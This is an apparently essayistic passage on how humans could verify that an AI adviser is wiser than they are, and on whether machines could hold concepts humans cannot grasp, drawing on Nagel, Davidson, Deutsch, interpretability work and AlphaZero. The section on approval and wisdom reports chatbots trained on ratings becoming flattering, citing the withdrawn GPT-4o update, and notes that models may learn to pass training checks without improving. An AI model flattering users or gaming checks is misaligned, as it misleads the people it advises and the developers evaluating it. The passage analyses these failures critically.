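This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Any competent reader would notice this error, but other statements are much longer. Stating the classification of finite simple groups in Lean takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Xena also reports that OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. A checker would correctly accept such code, and a careless reader would then wrongly believe that the main result had been verified.

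### Advice that people can test only once

Nobody has written a precise statement of this kind for a good life or a good constitution. Socrates goes on to doubt that a city would benefit even if every task went to someone who knew how to do it. Its generals would win battles and its shipwrights would build sound ships, but the war might still not be worth fighting.

Suppose a machine advises a town of nine thousand people to move away from its river. The town moves, which breaks up neighbourhoods and costs a great deal. Thirty years later there has been no flood. Some people call the move a waste, while others call it sensible insurance and say the new town is nicer anyway. The old town no longer exists, so nobody can see how its people would have felt about staying. Anyone judging the machine's advice has only this one result, which came late and is disputed.

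One result is weak evidence of wisdom, even when everyone agrees on whether it was good. Suppose a wise adviser's major decisions turn out well 80 per cent of the time, and a mediocre adviser's 60 per cent. If you start with even odds that your adviser is the wise one, a single success should raise your confidence only to 57 per cent (0.8/1.4). Ten successes out of ten would raise it to about 95 per cent. But if each decision takes thirty years to show its results, and the decisions come one after another, observing ten would take three centuries.

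The results of smaller decisions appear sooner. If a machine advised a million families about caring for an elderly parent, researchers could compare them within a few years with similar families that had no such advice. They would have to agree on what to measure, but that may be easier than for a whole town, since nearly everyone wants fewer falls and family feuds. It is less clear what the comparison would tell us about the machine's advice on constitutions. Williams raises a similar doubt about mathematics, pointing out that models able to solve the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

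### Partial checks

When people can't wait for the final result, or can't agree on it, they can still check some things that ought to be true of wise advice.

One check is whether the advice is consistent. You can describe the same quarrel to a machine twice, once as the husband and once as the wife, and see whether it sides with whoever is asking. Even if you don't know who is right, you know they can't both be entirely right. Early ChatGPT failed this kind of check when it gave contradictory advice about sacrificing one life to save five. Regnault tested his thermometers for consistency in much the same way.

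But foolish advice can also be consistent. An adviser that always says "do what your eldest brother wants" never contradicts itself. Wise advice can also seem inconsistent. A machine might tell one widow to sell her house and another, whose situation looks the same, to keep hers. It may have detected a difference that we missed, or one that humans have no concept for. We can ask it what the difference is, and we should probably be suspicious if it can never explain.

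Another check is *later endorsement* by the people the advice affected. Opinions from years later are more informative than opinions from the same day, when a customer may still be pleased that a flatterer praised his poems. But advice can change the values people use to judge it. Members of a strict sect, for example, may be very glad they joined. To correct for this, researchers could also ask those who left, those who refused to join, and the relatives who had to live with the consequences. They could also tell people exactly how the adviser influenced them and see whether they still approve.

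Good explanations allow a stronger check, because they can bring a novice closer to expertise. Socrates says that craftsmen can usually recognise others in their own craft, so a doctor who wants recognition could teach the patient some medicine. The check is whether people handle new cases better afterwards, rather than whether they enjoyed the explanation. A couple who have understood a good counsellor should manage their next quarrel better, even without the counsellor. A charming but false explanation would be much less likely to help them.

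Mathematicians are now trying to learn from the Riemann proof in this way. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants other mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". If the ideas in the Riemann proof help people prove other theorems, that will be evidence of insight that the 17 million lines alone could not provide.

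People can check a machine's wisdom by having it teach them, but they can confirm only as much of it as they are able to learn. A chess master can teach a beginner enough to see that the master is good, but not exactly how good.

### Approval and wisdom

Machines may seem wiser than they are because companies usually train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare two answers and choose the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted scores. When raters can't tell a wise answer from one that only sounds wise, this process rewards whichever sounds better.

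A chatbot that always gives the answer with the higher predicted score can also exaggerate a slight human weakness. If people prefer a flattering answer to a wise one 55 per cent of the time in some kind of case, the chatbot will flatter them in every such case, even though they chose the wise answer 45 per cent of the time.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Early tests with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The persuasion experiments also suggested that people often don't notice when they are being misled.

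The objection shows that approval, especially on the same day as the advice, is poor evidence of superior wisdom, but a machine trained on approval could still be wise. People often recognise good advice, so this training rewards some of it, and developers can also train on results. However, a machine may learn to pass any check used in training without becoming wiser. If it is trained to be consistent, for example, it may learn to give the same foolish answer every time. Developers would therefore be sensible to keep some checks out of training.

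A proof gets no credit from Lean's checkers for sounding modest or agreeing with the user. People can prove mathematically that a checker never accepts a false theorem, but they can't prove anything similar about a panel of human raters.

### Superior wisdom that nobody recognises

All these difficulties are about how people could find out that a machine is wiser than they are, and they don't show that no machine could be. Alpöge's proof was already correct on the Friday morning, before anyone else had checked it and before the certificate on Saturday. In Goldman's terms, someone can be an expert without having the reputation of one.

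The two claims would amount to the same thing if wisdom were response-dependent in the strong sense that being wise just meant seeming wise to suitable judges. There could then be no wisdom that every suitable judge failed to recognise. If the suitable judges are people who have had plenty of time, know how things turned out and have learned what they can from the machine, they might recognise a good deal that we would miss today. If they are whoever happens to be around, the view is hard to believe. Few people now think that an Athenian jury settled whether Socrates was wise by condemning him to death.

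The opposite mistake is to excuse a machine's strange advice because a wiser mind might well seem strange to us. It might, but the same reasoning would excuse any advice from any adviser, including a machine that had broken down. Most advice that looks foolish is foolish, so we need other evidence, such as a good track record, before wisdom becomes a likely explanation. A passenger whose driver has reached the airport on time forty times can reasonably accept an odd left turn, but on a first ride it would be better to ask about the route.

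## Whether a machine could have thoughts that humans cannot grasp

A machine might advise one widow to sell her house and another, in a similar situation, to keep hers. It may be able to explain why in a sentence, or it may have noticed something that no human could understand, however patiently it explained. Many people have the second possibility in mind when they call a future superintelligence alien. Human concepts would then seem to be of little use in explaining why such a machine is wise.

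A thought can exceed human understanding in at least four ways, and most of them are less mysterious than this.

It can be *too long to follow*. Alpöge's original proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which computers checked in November 2026, had 17 million lines. Someone who read one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 142 years to finish it, even if every line were easy. (The 76,000-line version would take less than eight months.)

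A machine's thought can be unlikely to occur to any human but clear once stated. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) imagine a pattern inside a language model that makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". A child could understand this pattern, even though nobody would think to look for it.

A thought can be *learnable only with training*. When a grandmaster calls a chess position "a bit loose", a beginner won't understand this from a definition, but playing a few thousand games would help.

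Finally, a thought can be *ungraspable in principle*, so that no amount of time, explanation or practice would be enough to grasp it. In a blog post for Oxford University Press (2017), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber gives the example of a squirrel, which can't represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece. He admits that nobody can give a similar example for humans, since anyone who gave one would have to grasp it.

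### From nine-year-olds to everyone

Hofweber (2018) asks in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* whether any truths are *ineffable* for us, meaning that we are in principle incapable of representing them in thought or language. Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there could be such truths. People with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand the theory of relativity. If everyone in a species were like that, relativity would still be true, but no member of the species could ever grasp it. We may be in the same position compared with some other possible being.

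It is hard to deny that such a species is possible. The comparison with ourselves is weaker, because some minds could have a limit without every mind having one. Perhaps there is a threshold of general intelligence above which a mind can understand anything, and humans are above it. But Nagel's argument requires only that we might have limits, and the example makes it hard to rule that out just by reflecting on what "truth" means.

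The argument also depends on who counts as "we". When Nagel asks what we could conceive, he doesn't include people with a permanent mental age of nine. By the same reasoning, someone whose brain had grown enough to understand the machine would no longer be one of us. "Ungraspable in principle" therefore means that minds with roughly our present abilities could not grasp the thought, though our descendants might.

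The philosopher Colin McGinn gives a more specific version of Nagel's suggestion. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) defines a kind of mind as *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but that doesn't make electrons any less real. McGinn also imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could never think about atoms, so it could never explain why water boils, but it might still notice that boiling needs an explanation. Human minds evolved too, and McGinn sees no guarantee that they can solve every problem they notice. He thinks they can't explain how the brain produces consciousness.

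McGinn seems right that there is no guarantee humans can understand everything, but his own discussion suggests caution about declaring any particular subject beyond them. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke believed that people would never have a true science of matter, because their ideas of it were too closely tied to what they could perceive. McGinn concedes that this now looks wrong. Locke had good evidence that people did not understand matter, but much weaker evidence that they never would.

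Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses people being unable to produce a true theory with their being unable to make intuitive sense of it once they have it. A theory can also make intuitive sense and be false, as with the theory that the sun goes round the earth. McGinn's evidence is that the mind-body problem bewilders people. This suggests that a true solution might never feel satisfying, but not that nobody could produce one.

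A machine could give us equations that predict very accurately which marriages will last, and marriage counsellors might use the equations for decades without feeling that they understood them. Whether that counts as grasping the machine's insight depends on which kind of understanding we want.

Another difficulty is that ordinary research seems never to run into facts that humans can't represent. Hofweber suggests an explanation in a post on the Blog of the APA, *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2* (2017). If you add, subtract or multiply whole numbers, you always get another whole number, so someone who did only these operations would never meet a half. Similarly, whenever we can represent a fact or event, we might also be able to represent its explanation or cause, so we would never notice that there are facts we can't represent.

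This could be true of reality as a whole, but it would be a strange way to defend the claim that a machine adviser has thoughts we cannot grasp. The machine's advice to the widow is an event we can represent. If the hypothesis is right, we can also represent whatever caused it, including whatever the machine noticed. So ineffable facts of this hidden kind couldn't have made the advice so good.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

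The best-known argument against wholly alien thought is in Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories through which a mind organises its experience, and two minds have different schemes if nobody can translate the language of one into that of the other. Davidson doubts that we could recognise a language that we couldn't translate at all. To take a noise as an assertion, we have to credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could do that without interpreting what the speaker says. If every attempt at translation fails, we have as much reason to think that the noises aren't a language as to think that they are one we can't translate.

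One might argue that a chain of translations could lead to a language we cannot translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians were really translating. If they told us so, we might wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian correctly.

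Davidson objects to defining an alien scheme as one that is "largely true but not translatable" because, he argues, we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and to say so we have to use an English sentence that translates the German one. Without a translation, it is unclear what we mean by calling a foreign sentence true.

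Davidson then considers languages that we can translate only in part. Suppose a friend sees a ketch, a type of two-masted boat, and says "Look at that handsome yawl". You decide whether the friend has mistaken the boat or uses "yawl" differently from you by assuming that the friend is right about most other things. Davidson thinks all interpretation works like this. Because we can understand speakers only by assuming they are right about most things, he concludes that we could never have good reason to judge their concepts or beliefs radically different from ours.

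Davidson's argument is fairly strong against the possibility of a mind that has nothing in common with ours, but a superintelligence probably wouldn't be that alien. Today's language models learn from human writing and speak excellent English. The more realistic worry is that a superintelligence could discuss nearly everything with us and still have a few thoughts we couldn't understand. Davidson accepts that we can make sense of local failures of translation when most of the translation succeeds.

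The reply about Saturnian is also less convincing if we have other evidence. Suppose the Saturnians had interpreted for us reliably in a thousand business deals, and the parts of a Plutonian medical text that they could pass on had cured several diseases. It would be reasonable to think that the rest of the text also made sense. People already accept computer-checked proofs that they can't follow.

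Davidson's conclusion is about what we could judge, but Nagel is asking what could exist. Nagel accuses Davidson of idealism, meaning here the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. A philosopher in the species with a permanent mental age of nine might use Davidson's argument to dismiss the idea of truths that none of them could grasp, but would be wrong.

*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, an online essay, suggests a way for Davidson to accept this. A child's language can state truths that the child can't conceive, and our language may be able to state truths that we can't conceive. If so, every truth could have an English translation, but some of the translations would be impossible for any English speaker to understand.

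### Unlimited time and paper

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to Nagel and McGinn. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that everything in the world has an explanation within human reach. He calls people "universal explainers" and expects that an AI would be one too, not different in kind from us. In his view, if the machine's only advantages were speed and memory, we could make up for them with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. His quotation from Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I," appears in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book.

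An analogy with computers makes attractive the view that humans could grasp any thought a machine could have. A universal computer can run any program any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. A person can follow the steps of any program with pencil and paper, so with unlimited time and paper they can compute whatever a superintelligence can. If understanding is a kind of computation, it may seem to follow that the person can also understand whatever the superintelligence understands.

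The inference fails because a person can follow a program's steps without understanding what the program does. Like the person who worked Turing's "paper machine", a clerk who knew nothing about chess could carry out by hand the rules of a program that beats every grandmaster. The clerk would produce brilliant moves and have no idea why the bishop went to g5. One could say that the clerk, the rules and the paper together understand chess, but then the understanding belongs to the whole system, and a person who wants an explanation still does not have one.

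A contributor to the discussion gives a more extreme example, the Ackermann function, which has a short definition and enormous values. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, the contributor could probably calculate the value for 5 and 5, but this would have little to do with understanding it. Understanding something means being able to fit it into a picture of the world, connect it with other things and rework it when circumstances change. The contributor also imagines teaching a kindergarten child the symbols used in advanced physics. The child could learn to manipulate them, but wouldn't know what they were for and might not notice if she forgot them.

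This is not a fair refutation of Deutsch, who may not base universal explanation on universal computation. Another contributor, alanf, says the quoted passages aren't about computational universality. On this defence, if people learn how to write a program with general intelligence, any limit on what they can understand would have to come from something other than memory or speed. If they don't learn how to write one, no such machine will exist.

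Recent AI development has weakened the second half of this defence. Developers now produce very capable models by training them on data, without being able to explain most of what happens inside them, so people can build a mind without first understanding how it thinks. If universal explanation doesn't follow from universal computation, it needs other support. The success of science is some evidence for it, but a participant in the same discussion points out that if there were something humans couldn't think of, they wouldn't be able to think of it. We would therefore see a long record of successful explanations whether or not humans can explain everything.

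Even if Deutsch is right that human understanding is limited only by time and memory, those limits can put ideas out of reach. A person would die before understanding an idea that took four hundred years to grasp. A person also can't hold a million facts in mind at once, and writing them down doesn't completely solve the problem, because people see connections mainly among the things they are thinking about.

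### Locating a thought without interpreting it

These philosophers argued about minds in general, but researchers can now look inside language models. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether researchers might find thoughts there that humans cannot grasp. They define a *xeno-representation* as a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept.

While a language model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can often find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to something familiar. For example, some models have a pattern connected with refusing requests. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. In this case, researchers know both where the pattern is and what it means.

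Pierucci and colleagues distinguish locating a representation inside a model from interpreting it. Researchers might find a pattern that recurs in many contexts and observe the same effects every time they change it, yet have no good account of what it represents. The paper's proposed way to look for such cases is to start with stable patterns inside the model instead of human labels. Researchers would first test whether changing a pattern has more specific effects than changing numbers inside the model at random, and only then ask what the pattern means.

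One pattern imagined in the paper responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late step that alters a program's result, and a picture whose main object turns out to be part of the background. "A surprise that makes you reinterpret what came before" roughly describes what these have in common, but the model might be using a more exact distinction.

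Humans might be able to learn this distinction even if they have no word for it. After seeing a few hundred examples with the model's answers, people might begin to sort new cases correctly, as children learn to tell teasing from bullying without a definition. A xeno-representation may therefore be graspable in principle. Pierucci and colleagues hope for partial translation and, where possible, eventual understanding.

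### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the possible distinctions inside a model outnumber those that humans can describe. They treat a property as the set of internal states that have it. A description is a finite string of symbols, so we can list all descriptions as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, with shorter ones first. The argument idealises the model as having infinitely many states, from which we can choose an endless sequence s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.

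We can now define a property D by going through both lists together. State s₁ has D if and only if d₁ doesn't apply to it, s₂ has D if and only if d₂ doesn't apply to it, and so on. D differs from the property d₁ describes in the case of s₁, and from every other described property in the same way, so no description in the list picks out D. This is a version of the mathematician Georg Cantor's proof that any set has more subsets than members.

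The last paragraph could describe D, even though the original language cannot, because it used a richer language, which is needed to discuss all the descriptions in the original one. That richer language will leave out other properties. So the proof shows that no single language describes every property, but it doesn't identify a property that no language could describe.

Real computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a real model has only finitely many states. If it has N states, it has 2ᴺ possible properties, and each has a finite description, such as a list of the states that have it. The difficulty is the length of these descriptions. A toy network of 40 on-off switches has 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. Specifying an arbitrary property of this network takes one bit per state, or about 137 gigabytes, and nearly all of its properties have no description much shorter than that.

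None of this proves that any trained model uses an indescribable property. Most of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that serve no purpose in a model. The same mathematics applies to a bath of water if we treat the positions of its molecules as exact numbers, and that is no reason to think the bath has thoughts beyond human understanding. Also, a distinction that a model uses has to affect its later steps, and those steps follow from the numbers fixed by training. These numbers fit in a very large but finite file, so every distinction the model uses has at least one finite description. That description may be too long for a human to follow, which would put the distinction beyond our understanding even though it can be described.

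Pierucci and colleagues say that whether trained models contain such representations is an empirical question, and they call their examples hypothetical.

So far, researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside models. This could be because the models learned nearly everything from human writing, or because researchers searched mainly for concepts they could name. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to Fermi's question of why we have seen no aliens in such a large universe.

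Training models to cooperate with one another might produce stranger concepts. In one experiment, agents developed a code that let them do a joint task almost perfectly, but people found the code hard to interpret. In another, agents that started with human language drifted away from it when rewarded only for completing the task.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "explanatory optimism" for the contrary conjecture that models have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and incomprehensible to humans. The paper notes that something like this seems to be a precondition for research into how models work. That gives researchers a good reason to proceed as if the conjecture were true, but it isn't evidence for the conjecture.

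### Chess lessons for grandmasters

The best evidence that humans can learn a machine's new concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players didn't have, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

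The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that went with particular plans. They kept only concepts that were new, meaning that they contained something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. Each concept also had to be teachable, which they tested by checking whether it helped another AI player that didn't already have it. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

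Four of the world's best players took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of positions below are calculated from the percentages.

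| Player | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but these numbers are small, and the fourth player solved only one more position than before. No comparison group tried both sets of positions without a lesson, so the second set may have been easier.

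The players' comments make the result more convincing. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, to provoke an enemy pawn into attacking it, and then retreated to the natural square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the enemy king that later made a queen sacrifice possible. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained why it worked. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four positions before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

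A grandmaster failed to learn another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space, with less concern than usual for the king's safety. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, which affect what they consider relevant. AlphaZero never learned those rules. It also chose moves as if its opponent would play perfectly and regardless of how long a win would take, whereas a tired human may prefer a simple position.

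The experiment shows that humans can grasp some of a superhuman machine's new concepts. It can't show that they can grasp every such concept, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts for being teachable and taught these to players who were already close to understanding them. An average club player might have learned nothing from the same positions.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players could learn AlphaZero's concepts from examples without having names for them. People may need new words to discuss such concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words both for machine concepts that people want to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach to machines.

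One reason to coin new words for machine concepts is that existing words can mislead. Researchers once found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would have reminded everyone that the model's distinction probably differs from the human one in ways nobody had yet examined.

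Researchers tested the proposal by adding new words to a model's vocabulary. The model learned what each word meant from examples of preferred responses, while the rest of the model stayed the same. One word let people control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own standard for a good response, so people could use it in a request and see what kind of answer the model gave.

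Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to explain anything new with a longer description in existing words, but think these descriptions would often be too cumbersome to use. People could manage without the word "house", but they would have to go through the tedium of describing a house every time, and they couldn't easily form "houseboat" and "courthouse".

A new word can make a concept easier to discuss without making it easier to understand. Go players talk about "move 37", a famously surprising move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, but according to Hewitt and colleagues, nobody yet understands the general idea behind it. They expect a new word to help when a concept is just beyond what people already understand and people can learn it with some guidance. For a much more distant concept, people might learn a series of intermediate ones first, though nobody knows whether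 such a series always exists.

### Superior insight into people

If a machine understood people better than we do, many of its insights might be like AlphaZero's bishop move, new to us but learnable. Humans have made such discoveries themselves. The word "gaslighting" comes from a 1938 play in which a husband manipulates his wife into doubting her own sanity. People could have described such behaviour before, but the word made it easier to recognise. A machine that had read millions of family quarrels might identify a dozen more such patterns, name them, and teach them with examples. People could check that they had learned the patterns by predicting which quarrels would pass without lasting harm.

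Moral insight is harder to pass on than insight into chess. Players who learned from AlphaZero could see the point of its plans because they already wanted to win. But someone could learn to predict exactly which presents a Victorian duchess would call vulgar without coming to believe that vulgarity matters. In the same way, people might learn to sort actions exactly as a machine does without seeing why the distinction should affect what they do. A machine could show them the point of a new moral distinction if the distinction connected with things they already cared about, such as fairness or not humiliating anyone. Otherwise, they would have little reason to regard it as a moral distinction.

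In *Golem XIV*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined a military supercomputer that loses interest in war and lectures to humans about their place in nature. Golem has to simplify its thoughts so that its audience can follow them. Because Lem wrote the lectures, they contain only thoughts that a human could have, and readers have to assume that Golem has thoughts beyond those.

People could still describe a mind that had thoughts nobody else could grasp. A five-year-old can't understand relativity, but she can know that her mother is good at physics. Similarly, the widows might find over many years that the machine's advice about houses turned out well for people like them, and call it a wise adviser without knowing what it had noticed. But they couldn't use its insight to advise a neighbour, or tell when the machine had misapplied it.
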